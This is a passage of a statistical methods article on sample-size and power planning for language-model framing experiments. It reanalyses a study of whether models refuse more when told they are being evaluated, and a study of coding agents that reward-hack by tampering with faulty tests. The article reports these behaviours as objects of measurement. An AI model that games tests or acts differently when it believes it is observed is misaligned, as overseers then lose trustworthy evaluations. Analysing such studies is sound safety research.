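Fourteen traces with five runs are enough to detect a 30-point effect, but the 95% interval would be about ±21 points. An estimate of 30 points would have an interval from about 9 to 51 points, which excludes zero but is too wide to show whether the effect is modest or very large.

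To plan for a margin of error h instead of a significant result, the formula is

T ≈ 1.96² × V / h² + 2.

With five runs, a margin of ±10 points needs about 55 traces and ±5 points needs about 214. This formula doesn't include the size of the effect, so a large effect needs as many traces as a small one for the same margin, unless it changes the variances.

Small experiments also tend to overestimate the effects they detect. Suppose the true effect is 10 points and a researcher uses 14 traces with five runs. The estimate has to be at least about 21 points to be significant, which happens in about 15% of experiments, and the significant estimates average about 24 points. If researchers publish only significant results, the published estimates will average more than twice the true effect. With a true effect of 30 points, significant estimates average about 33, so the exaggeration is slight.

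This is a good reason not to base the next experiment's size on a published estimate. The formula gives about 21 traces for an effect of 24 points, but if the true effect is 10 points, an experiment with 21 traces will usually miss it.

### Comparing models and testing several framings

Researchers often want to know whether a framing affects one model more than another. Suppose the effect is 30 points in one model and 15 in the other. The difference to detect is 15 points, half the first effect, so it requires four times as many traces. The variances of the two effects also add, which doubles the number of traces needed. If 14 traces are enough to detect the first model's effect, comparing the models takes about 99.

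Giving both models the same traces reduces the number needed if the framing tends to affect both models on the same traces. If the two models' true effects on individual traces have a correlation of 0.5, the number falls to 67.

Finding a significant effect in one model but not in another, when each is tested separately, does not show that the effects differ. If two models have the same true effect and are tested independently with 80% power each, exactly one of the tests will be significant in 32% of experiments.

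Each extra comparison between framings adds another chance of a false positive. Four framings can form six pairs. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of the six tests needs a p-value below 0.83%. The 1.96 in the formula becomes 2.64, and detecting a 30-point difference with five runs takes about 23 traces instead of 14. If three of the framings only need comparing with the fourth, there are three tests, which take about 19 traces.

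The number of observations needed grows slowly with the number of tests, but the increase can be large when there are hundreds. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, compared all 666 pairs of 37 models. It used Holm's correction, which applies Bonferroni's threshold to the smallest p-value and gradually looser ones to the rest. With 100 observations, the smallest effect that a single test could detect with 80% power was 0.28 standard deviations. After correction it was 0.48, and detecting an effect of 0.28 with the same power would take about three times as many observations.

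Splitting a fixed budget among many questions can also leave too few trials for any of them. *CogArena* (2026) puts agents through psychology experiments, one of which tests whether they prefer to spare law-abiding people in moral dilemmas. Detecting a preference as strong as people's (68%, against 50% by chance) takes about 50 trials, but the benchmark allocates six.

### The limit set by few wordings

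All these numbers apply only if the claim is about one particular text for each framing. If the claim is about framings in general, adding traces stops helping once variation between wordings accounts for most of the error.

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, show that when people in a psychology experiment respond to a fixed number of words or faces, adding people raises power only up to a limit, which can be well below 100%. Suppose an experiment has eight words, four in each condition, and differences between words account for 30% of the variance. By their formula, its power to detect an effect of half a standard deviation can't exceed about 20%, no matter how many people take part. With 32 words the limit is about 70%. They cite a review of one research area in which the average study had 80 participants and 12 targets.

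In a framing experiment, traces take the place of people and wordings the place of words. With a standard deviation of 8 points between wordings, as before, the limits for a 20-point effect are roughly:

| Wordings per framing | Highest possible power |
|---|---|
| 2 | 30% |
| 3 | 64% |
| 4 | 84% |

With one wording per framing, no valid test of the general claim exists.

Judd and colleagues also show that giving each participant different targets is always more powerful than giving everyone the same ones, if the number of responses stays the same. This often isn't feasible when the targets are photographs of faces, but new wordings are easy to write. A researcher could write a new wording for every run, which would take 75 wordings per framing for 15 traces with five runs each. Differences between wordings would then average out like run noise, and 15 traces would be enough to detect a 30-point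 effect, only one trace more than without any variation in wording. Someone would still have to check that all 150 texts across the two framings express the intended framing.

### More traces or more runs

Whether to add traces or runs depends on what each costs. Let c_t be the cost of obtaining a trace, including any checking by people, and c_g the cost of one output. Each trace needs R outputs under each framing, so an experiment costs

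T(c_t + 2R c_g).

The variance of the effect is (τ² + (w₀ + w₁)/R)/T. For a fixed budget, the variance is smallest when the product of the two expressions is smallest. T cancels from this product, and only two of the remaining terms depend on R: 2Rτ²c_g, which grows with the number of runs, and (w₀ + w₁)c_t/R, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

R* = √( (w₀ + w₁)c_t / (2τ²c_g) ).

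In the invented experiment, the best number of runs is 1.15 × √(c_t/c_g), or about five if a trace takes as many resources as 20 outputs. The table shows the total resources then needed to detect a 30-point effect with 80% power, measured in outputs.

| Runs per framing | Traces | Outputs | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 62 | 682 |
| 3 | 17 | 102 | 442 |
| 5 | 14 | 140 | 420 |
| 10 | 12 | 240 | 480 |
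| 20 | 11 | 440 | 660 |

With three to ten runs per trace, the total cost is within 15% of the minimum, so a rough estimate of the costs is enough. If traces are free, one run per trace is cheapest. *Power, Dominance, and Constraint* gives similar advice for psychology, where adding participants increases statistical power the most.

Zhou and colleagues derived the same kind of formula for the score of one model:

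R* = √( w c_p / (b² c_g) ),

where c_p is the cost of a problem. It has no factor of 2 because there is only one condition, and it contains the between-problem variance b² instead of the effect variance. On their programming problems w was only 0.28 times b², so five runs were optimal only if a problem cost as much as 88 generated answers. In the invented framing experiment, where pairing cancels much of the variation between traces, five runs are already optimal when a trace costs 19 outputs.

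Their curve was also flat. If problems cost ten times as much as that, using five runs instead of the best number would widen the interval by 1.3%, and if they cost a tenth as much, by 9%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main reason to repeat runs on their benchmark is to estimate the variances, for which two or three runs are enough.

When a researcher can't get more traces, adding runs can help, but only up to a point. With 12 traces, ten runs per framing would give 80% power to detect a 30-point effect, but with eight traces, no number of runs would be enough. More answers per question also help on a fixed benchmark. By Miller's formula, with 198 questions and plausible variances, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

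### When the claim is about a fixed set

If the conclusion only needs to hold for the traces in the experiment, τ² drops out and more runs can make up for having few traces. Detecting a 30-point effect then takes about 21 outputs under each framing, so five traces with five runs each are enough.

Published calculations of how many times to repeat a benchmark usually concern this narrower question. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend using power analysis to choose the number of runs. They found a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs on the same 500 tasks. With that much variation, telling two agents apart takes 9 runs of each if their scores differ by 2 points and 36 runs of each if they differ by 1 point.

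Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonBENCH*, ran each combination of model, prompting strategy and benchmark 30 times and justified this number with two calculations. The first showed that a difference of 5 points is detectable with 90% power if the standard deviation between runs is at most 2.1 points. The second showed that if the standard deviation were actually 4 points, nine runs would give 80% power to detect that it exceeds 2.1.

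The nine runs only establish that scores vary a lot. But detecting a 5-point difference with 90% power takes about 15 runs of each system if the standard deviation is 4 points, and 30 runs are comfortably enough. The median 95% interval for a prompting strategy was about 5 points wide after three runs, 2.3 after ten and 1.7 after thirty. These intervals describe reruns of the same test sets, which had between 50 and 109 items, so we can infer little from them about how the systems would do on new items.

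In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) consider how to divide a fixed number of outputs among a fixed set of tasks. They had five recorded results for each of 880 programming tasks and tried to estimate the average of all 4,400 results from 1,100 of them. Their method takes one random result from every task and a second from 220 random tasks. If the pairs rarely disagree, the unseen results probably resemble the seen ones, and the interval can be narrower. For 15 of 16 model configurations, their interval was narrower on average than one from 1,100 results drawn at random, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

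Part of that gain comes from covering every task, since a random draw of the same size would miss about a quarter of them. Counting disagreements also helped, because the intervals for all 16 configurations were wider without the count.

The method suits large benchmarks with consistent results. It was tested on artificial data where runs never disagreed and a tenth of the tasks had a repeat. With 128 tasks, its intervals were 31% wider than those from random sampling, but with 512 they were 34% narrower. For agents that had up to two attempts per run, its intervals were wider in 138 of 144 comparisons. An experiment with 30 traces is too small to benefit, but repeating only a random subset of traces is still a way to estimate run noise with fewer runs than repeating them all.

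### Simulating the planned analysis

The formulas assume equal numbers of runs and a simple average. For a mixed-effects model with other variables, simulation is more reliable. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend, proposes simulation because textbook power formulas treat repeated queries as independent. The R package simr automates simulation for mixed models. Lakens and Caldwell (2021) offer a similar tool for experiments with several factors, which handles interactions and corrections for multiple tests.

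The steps are short enough to program directly:

```
repeat 1,000 times:
    for each of T traces:
        draw u and v from their joint normal distribution
        p_live = 1 / (1 + exp(-(b0 + u)))
        p_test = 1 / (1 + exp(-(b0 + b1 + u + v)))
        draw R yes/no outputs with chance p_live
        draw R yes/no outputs with chance p_test
    run the planned analysis on all the outputs
    record the interval, and whether it excludes zero
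power = share of repeats whose interval excludes zero
```

The simulation can start with the values from the mixed-model example, b0 = −1.5 and b1 = 2.3, which give an average effect of 30 points. Lowering b1 to 1.5 reduces the effect to about 20 points. With 1,000 repeats, an estimated power of 80% has a margin of error of about ±2.5 points.

The researcher should also run the simulation with no average effect, to check that about 5% of the intervals exclude zero. This requires setting b1 to about −0.2. With b1 at zero, an average effect of about 2 points remains, because the random slopes spread the test rates out more than the live-use rates.

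Simulating data also helps catch fitting problems early. If the software fails to fit the model in a tenth of the repeats, it may well fail on the real data, so it is better to choose a simpler model before seeing the real data. The power estimate should include the failed fits, handled by whatever fallback the researcher has planned, because dropping them can make the power look higher than it is.

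### Planning from uncertain variances

Every calculation so far needs values for τ² and the run variances, which usually come from a pilot, and a small pilot estimates them imprecisely. If the pilot has ten traces with five runs and the true variances are those of the invented experiment, the estimate of V will typically lie between 0.3 and 2.1 times its true value. The researcher would then plan for as few as 6 traces or as many as 28, when the right number is 14.

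One remedy is to inflate the pilot's variance. Multiplying it by about 1.7 after a pilot of ten traces, or 1.4 after one of twenty, gives a value that is high enough in roughly 80% of pilots. (These factors assume normally distributed differences, so they are only a guide when the framing affects a few traces strongly.)

The pilot also has to resemble the main experiment. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) chose its sample size by resampling 5 to 60 simulated participants and 10 to 80 trials from an earlier data set and recording how the standard errors changed. The earlier data used different prompt wording, and the paper acknowledges that it never tested whether the variances carried over. This matters for framing experiments because new wording can change both the average effect and how much the effect varies between traces.

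Researchers can use a pilot to estimate variances, but they should not take the effect size from it, because a ten-trace estimate of the effect is too noisy and they are more likely to continue after a pilot that exaggerates it. Instead, Δ should be the smallest effect that would matter. For example, if a developer would rewrite a safety test only when the framing changed the result by at least 15 points, the experiment should have 80% power to detect a 15-point effect. With five runs, that takes about 51 traces, even if the expected effect is 30 points.

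The researcher can also revise the plan halfway. In blinded re-estimation, a program calculates the variance of the trace differences so far, or the share of discordant pairs, without revealing the average effect. The researcher then uses the result to recalculate how many traces are needed. Since this decision doesn't depend on whether the framing seems to work, it barely changes the rate of false positives.

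### Stopping early

Stopping as soon as the result is significant raises the false-positive rate. If the framing has no effect and a researcher tests at the 0.05 level after each fifth of the data, at least one of the five tests will be significant in about 14% of experiments. A standard correction for five equally spaced tests lowers each test's threshold to about 0.016, which brings the overall rate back to 5%. Researchers can then often stop early when the effect is large, although the estimated effect tends to be too large for the reason given above.

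Another option is to stop when the interval is narrow enough, wherever it lies. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, a package from the UK AI Security Institute that does this with a hierarchical Bayesian model. It stops repeating an item once that item's interval is narrow enough, and stops sampling a whole group of items once the interval for their average is narrow enough. It also stops when the intervals have almost stopped shrinking. When the estimated rate is below 1%, it treats the interval as five times wider than it is, to avoid stopping before a rare success appears.

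Pilditch tested the package on nine combinations of score type and performance level, with about 200 items and ten runs each. It would have made 57% to 97% of the outputs unnecessary, and 59% to 84% of those for yes/no scores. The scores at the stopping point differed from the scores from all the outputs by 0.6 points on average.

Agreement with the full run shows that stopping early changed the estimates little, but it doesn't show that the intervals were right. In a simulation of yes/no data, intervals with a nominal coverage of 94% contained the true value only about 80% of the time. Pilditch justifies Bayesian stopping by the principle that a posterior depends only on the prior and the data, not on why the researcher stopped. This principle is correct for posteriors but doesn't guarantee that intervals will contain the true value at the nominal rate.

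For a framing experiment, the package's best idea is to stop repeating traces that give the same answer every time, like 1 and 2 in the earlier table, and use those runs on borderline traces instead. The analysis must then weight every trace equally, because the borderline traces will have the most outputs. The researcher should also present the traces in random order. The stopping rule should apply to the interval for the difference between framings, because that interval can be wide even when the intervals for the two separate rates are narrow.

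## Two published experiments examined

Two experiments from 2026 include enough statistical detail to check with the methods above. Both collected hundreds of outputs per condition from very few items, 20 requests in one and nine programming problems in the other.

### Evaluation framing and refusals

Burnat and Davidson's experiment closely resembles the invented one. They asked whether language models refuse more often when the prompt mentions an evaluation. Their 20 requests ranged from a plot summary of *Pride and Prejudice* to malware that steals passwords. Each request had two paraphrases, and each paraphrase appeared under an evaluation framing, a live-use framing and a neutral framing that called it "a standalone request". Each model responded to every version seven times, once at temperature zero and three times at each of two higher temperatures. That makes 20 × 3 × 2 × 7 = 840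 outputs per model, or 14 for each request under each framing.

The main results are for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. It refused 59.3% of the time under the evaluation framing, 55.0% under the live-use framing and 47.5% under the neutral framing.

| Comparison | Difference | Wilcoxon p | Clustered regression p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, evaluation minus neutral | +11.8 points | 0.007 | 0.001 |
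| Refusal, live use minus neutral | +7.5 points | 0.088 | 0.086 |
| Refusal, evaluation minus live use | +4.3 points | 0.141 | 0.199 |
| Harmful answers, evaluation minus live use | −3.6 points | 0.024 | 0.175 |

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test takes one difference per item, ranks the nonzero ones by size and compares the ranks of the positive and negative differences. Like the t interval on trace differences, it correctly treats the experiment as 20 observations, but it doesn't give an interval in percentage points. The regression's published standard errors, with the t multiplier for 20 items, imply intervals of roughly 4 to 20 points for the 11.8-point effect and −3 to 11 points for the 4.3-point effect.

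Clustering by item narrows these intervals. Treating the outputs as independent would give the 11.8-point effect a standard error of 4.2 points, while the clustered regression implies about 3.6. The standard error is smaller because comparing the conditions on the same items removes more variation than is added by the effect differing from item to item.

The 11.8-point effect is the largest, but it doesn't measure the difference between evaluation and live use, which is the comparison Burnat and Davidson pre-registered (fixed in advance). Nearly two thirds of the 11.8 points also appear under the live-use framing. Perhaps OLMo refuses more whenever the prompt describes any context. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues found something similar in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), using 200 harmful prompts and 35 other models. Compliance fell by an average of 4.8 points when the prompt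 mentioned a grader and by 5.8 points when it described a real situation.

Under the judge's instructions, empty responses counted as refusals, and about half of OLMo's outputs on the more harmful requests were empty. Part of the effect could therefore be a change in how often the model returned nothing.

The data are good evidence that, with these exact texts, the evaluation framing made OLMo refuse more often on these 20 items than the neutral framing did, and reasonable evidence that it would do the same on similar requests. They do not show whether evaluation and live use differ, because the two paraphrases varied only the request and each framing had a single wording. Burnat and Davidson acknowledge that their evaluation wording, "internal safety evaluation", mixes the idea of a test with the idea of safety.

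### Where the analyses disagree

The tests lead to the same conclusion about refusals but not about harmful answers. OLMo gave 10 harmful answers out of 280 under the evaluation framing and 20 out of 280 under the live-use framing. The rate was lower under evaluation on six items and the same on the other 14. One item accounted for 29 of the 48 harmful answers across all three framings. The Wilcoxon test limits that item's influence by using ranks, whereas the item dominates the regression.

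The published p-value of 0.024 probably comes from a large-sample approximation, because an exact test with six nonzero differences can't give a p-value below 0.031. The hypothesis would have counted as supported if either refusals or harmful answers had differed, so the Bonferroni threshold is 0.025. Only the approximate p-value meets that threshold, so neither p-value is conclusive.

Burnat and Davidson pre-registered the clustered regression as their primary analysis but made the Wilcoxon test primary for the pilot because 20 clusters are few, which is a sensible reason. In the pre-registered regression, however, neither outcome differed significantly between evaluation and live use.

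The researchers avoided a mixed-effects model because 20 items are too few to estimate its variances well, and planned to use one as a check in a later study with at least 480 items. This is reasonable, but the model they describe has only random intercepts, and it would need a random slope for the framing at any number of items. For a simple difference between two framings, a t interval on the item differences would have avoided the problem.

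Burnat and Davidson did run a bootstrap and a Bayesian model, but to test whether the difference between the evaluation and neutral framings changed between OLMo's base and instruction-tuned versions, so these analyses can't confirm the 11.8-point effect itself. On refusals, the regression gave p = 0.050 and the bootstrap, which resampled whole items, gave p = 0.062. On harmful answers, the regression gave p = 0.025 and the bootstrap gave p = 0.18, although the effect had the same direction in 99.5% of the resamples. They attributed the 0.18 to unstable standard errors in resamples with hardly any harmful answers and kept 0.025 as their main result, but when the disagreement comes from so few harmful answers, it is safer to call the result unclear.

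The Bayesian model gave much less uncertainty, with a probability of over 99.9% for the direction of both changes. This is partly because it has only random intercepts, but its uncertainty is too small even for a model of that kind. The comparison involves four refusal rates, from two versions of OLMo under two framings. If all the outputs were independent, the standard error of the comparison on the log-odds scale would be 0.26, and the clustered regression gives 0.25. The Bayesian model gives 0.14, close to the 0.12 that would come from the uncertainty in only one of the four rates. The same is true of harmful answers, where the Bayesian model gives 0.33 and the uncertainty in one rate alone would give 0.32.

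The likely cause is the software they used, statsmodels' *BinomialBayesMixedGLM*. This Python routine approximates the posterior by one of two fast methods. One of these, variational Bayes, commonly ignores the correlations between coefficients, which would produce this pattern. Burnat and Davidson warn that the approximation can understate uncertainty in small samples, and leave a full calculation to later work.

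### A second judge

The study also compared OLMo with four other instruction-tuned models. All four refused less often under evaluation than under live use, by 7 to 20 points, while OLMo refused more often. In a clustered regression, all four differed significantly from OLMo on refusals, and three did on harmful answers.

These results came from one judge model, Qwen2.5-32B, which was given the request and the response but not the framing. Burnat and Davidson then had Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier from Meta, judge the same outputs. With Llama-Guard's labels, only one of the four models differed significantly from OLMo. Agreement between the judges, measured by Cohen's κ, ranged from −0.24 to 0.42 across models. The judges were measuring different things, since Qwen judged whether the model had actually helped with a harmful request, while Llama-Guard sometimes flagged a refusal as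 unsafe for naming the dangerous topic.

With the second judge, all four estimated differences kept their direction but became smaller, which weakens the claim that models differ but doesn't refute it. Llama-Guard labels responses only as safe or unsafe, so it provides no check on the refusal results. The choice of grader mattered even more in the experiment by Nayan and colleagues, where 21 of 140 framing effects were significant with a language model as judge, but only one was significant with a keyword-matching rule.

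### Forecasts from a pilot's own effect

Burnat and Davidson used their pilot and McNemar planning to forecast how many items they would need for 80% power. The forecasts were 103 items for refusals under evaluation versus neutral, 274 for refusals under live use versus neutral, 439 for harmful answers, and 884 for refusals under evaluation versus live use. They concluded that their planned 480 items would be too few for the last comparison.

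It is unclear whether the forecasts count trials or items, because the table calls them trial counts and the text compares them with numbers of items. The formula assumes one matched pair of outputs per item, but the design provides 14. Applying the variance formula to the published standard errors instead gives about 17 items for the 11.8-point effect and about 100 for the 4.3-point effect. If those effects were real, 480 items would be more than enough for both.

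The larger problem is that each forecast takes the pilot's own effect as the truth. For a fixed design, the number of items needed is then about

20 × (2.80/z)²,

where z is the pilot's estimate divided by its standard error. The forecast is therefore the pilot's significance test in another form. It also inherits all of the pilot's uncertainty. With a true effect of 4 points, at the bottom of the interval, the forecast of 103 would become about 900, and with 20 points it would be about 40. The interval for the 4.3-point effect includes zero, so the forecast of 884 has no upper limit.

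Sim (2019), in *Should treatment effects be estimated in pilot and feasibility studies?*, advises against planning medical trials from pilot estimates, partly because the estimates are so imprecise. *Sample size requirements to estimate key design parameters* found in simulations that trials planned this way tend to be underpowered, and suggested at least 70 subjects for a good estimate of a standard deviation.

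Burnat and Davidson's target of detecting a 10-point difference is a better starting point, because they chose it instead of estimating it. With the pilot's variance multiplied by 1.4, because the pilot had only 20 items, that target requires just over 30 items with 14 outputs per framing. A study of 480 items would mainly be useful for detecting smaller effects and for comparing kinds of request.

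### A reporting channel for coding agents

In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) studied coding agents that pass a test without properly solving the problem. Eight models each attempted nine programming problems with faulty tests, such as tests that reject correct answers. In the baseline condition, the agent had ordinary coding tools. A second condition added a tool for reporting the fault to a human, a third added a written policy against cheating, and a fourth added both. Each model attempted each problem five times per condition, giving 8 × 9 × 5 = 360 episodes per condition.

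Agents cheated in 23.6% of episodes at baseline, 15.0% with the reporting tool, 9.7% with the policy and 5.3% with both. In another condition, with only a short instruction in the prompt, they cheated in 16.9%.

Besides the framing, these conditions change what the agent can do and which rules it has, and the accompanying text states that reporting is always preferable to cheating. The combined prompt also instructs the agent to report a conflict between the task and the policy, whereas the policy-only prompt instructs it not to complete the task. The 18.3-point fall is therefore the effect of all these changes together. The two parts of the combined condition show no sign of reinforcing each other, since their separate odds ratios of 2.14 and 4.10 multiply to 8.8, close to the combination's 9.2.

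The definition of cheating also affects the size of the fall. Gomez counts any tampering with the tests as cheating, even if the submitted solution is correct. Leaving out the episodes with a correct solution lowers the baseline rate to about 15% and the combined rate to about 4%. The fall is then 12 points instead of 18, but the odds ratio is similar.

### How many observations the comparison contains

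Gomez's primary analysis, a mixed-effects logistic regression, gives an odds ratio of 9.18 (interval 5.01 to 16.83) for the baseline against the combined condition. The first of two sensitivity analyses compares conditions within each model and combines the results, treating the episodes within a model as independent, and gives 7.04. The second uses generalized estimating equations clustered by problem and gives 5.55 (interval 2.11 to 14.55).

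The last figure is lower mainly because it is a population-average odds ratio. Using the mixed model's estimated variances, the approximation given earlier converts 9.18 to about 5.1. More importantly, the interval clustered by problem is 59% wider than the mixed model's on the log scale.

Gomez also reports a design effect of 13.1, which leaves about 27 effective observations per condition. Baseline rates ranged from 2.5% to 77.5% across problems, and the intraclass correlation was 0.311. With 40 episodes per problem, the design effect is therefore 1 + 39 × 0.311.

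That number is right for the baseline rate but not for the comparison between conditions, because every condition used the same nine problems. *Design effect in multicenter studies* (Vierron and Giraudeau, 2009) covers the equivalent case of patients in several hospitals. The familiar formula applies when each hospital has patients from only one of the two groups. When both groups are equally common in every hospital, the design effect is 1 minus the intraclass correlation. Here that would be 0.69, giving the 360 episodes an effective sample size of more than 500. But the paper's model assumes that the treatment works equally well in every hospital.

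The interval clustered by problem shows where the experiment falls between these extremes. It implies a standard error of 0.49 for the log odds ratio, compared with 0.27 if all the episodes were independent. The square of their ratio, the design effect, is 3.4, so the 360 episodes per condition give about as much information about the odds ratio as 105 independent episodes would. If the effect were the same on every problem, a paired comparison would have a design effect below 1, so 3.4 suggests that the combination worked much better on some problems than on others. The estimate of the design effect is rough because there are only nine problems.

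The pairing may help much less when the change is measured in percentage points. If cheating fell to almost zero on every problem, each fall would be close to that problem's baseline rate, so the falls would vary between problems as much as the baseline rates do. The t interval for new problems would be about 18 ± 19 points, which includes zero, even though cheating had fallen on all nine problems and a sign-flip test would give p = 0.004. Calculating the actual interval requires the rates for each problem under each condition, which Gomez doesn't report.

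### Effects that differ between models

The mixed model has random intercepts for models and problems but no random slopes, so it assumes that each intervention changes the log-odds by the same amount for every model and problem. With 40 episodes per problem and condition, the linear version of such a regression includes only 1/79 of the between-problem variance in the effect when calculating the effect's squared standard error.

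The results by model make this assumption doubtful. Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated in 24.4% of episodes at baseline, 28.9% with the reporting tool and 31.1% with the policy. These rises are only two and three episodes out of 45, so they could be chance. But its rate doubled to 48.9% with the short instruction, while the overall rate fell.

A simple check is to calculate the fall in each model's cheating rate and apply the t interval to the eight falls.

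| Condition compared with baseline | Average fall | Interval across eight models | Mixed-model odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting tool | 8.6 points | −0.1 to 17.3 points | 2.1 (1.4 to 3.3) |
| Policy | 13.9 points | 5 to 23 points | 4.1 (2.5 to 6.7) |
| Both | 18.3 points | 9 to 28 points | 9.2 (5.0 to 16.8) |

The combined result is well supported, since cheating fell in all eight language models. The result for the reporting tool alone is much weaker than the mixed-effects model's p-value of 0.0008 suggests. These intervals treat the nine problems as fixed, and an interval for new models and new problems together would be wider.

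The intervals also apply only to models that cheat fairly often. Gomez screened 14 models and kept those that cheated in at least 8% of baseline episodes, or 4 out of 45. Across all 14, the baseline rate was 15%. The screening episodes appear to have also served as the baseline, so a model that passed only because it happened to cheat more than usual would seem to improve under any intervention. This bias is probably small, because most of the eight models kept were well above the threshold.

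### These nine problems and others

The evidence is strong for these eight models and nine problems. If they are treated as a fixed set, the pooled interval is wide enough, and for the combined condition it is 13 to 23 points.

Gomez also reports no detectable loss in the share of problems solved, which went from 50.6% to 52.5%. The interval for the change is −5.4 to 9.2 points, and it treats the episodes as independent. An interval computed from one difference per model is narrower, at about −3 to 7 points, so a loss of more than a few points is unlikely for similar models on these problems.

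Claims about new problems rest on nine clusters, one per problem. With the t multiplier and the correction for few clusters, the interval clustered by problem widens to about 1.7 to 18.5, which still excludes an odds ratio of 1. But the nine problems are all the faulty ones in the benchmark and come from a single programming site, so they aren't a random sample of faulty tests. Gomez calls the claim about new problems suggestive, which is fair.

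The statement that the combination eliminated cheating in six of the eight models should be read more cautiously. Each of the six had no cheating in 45 episodes, which gives an upper 95% bound of 6.4% for a single model's average cheating rate on these problems. For new problems of the same kind, the bound is 28% without assumptions about how much problems differ, because the experiment included only nine problems.
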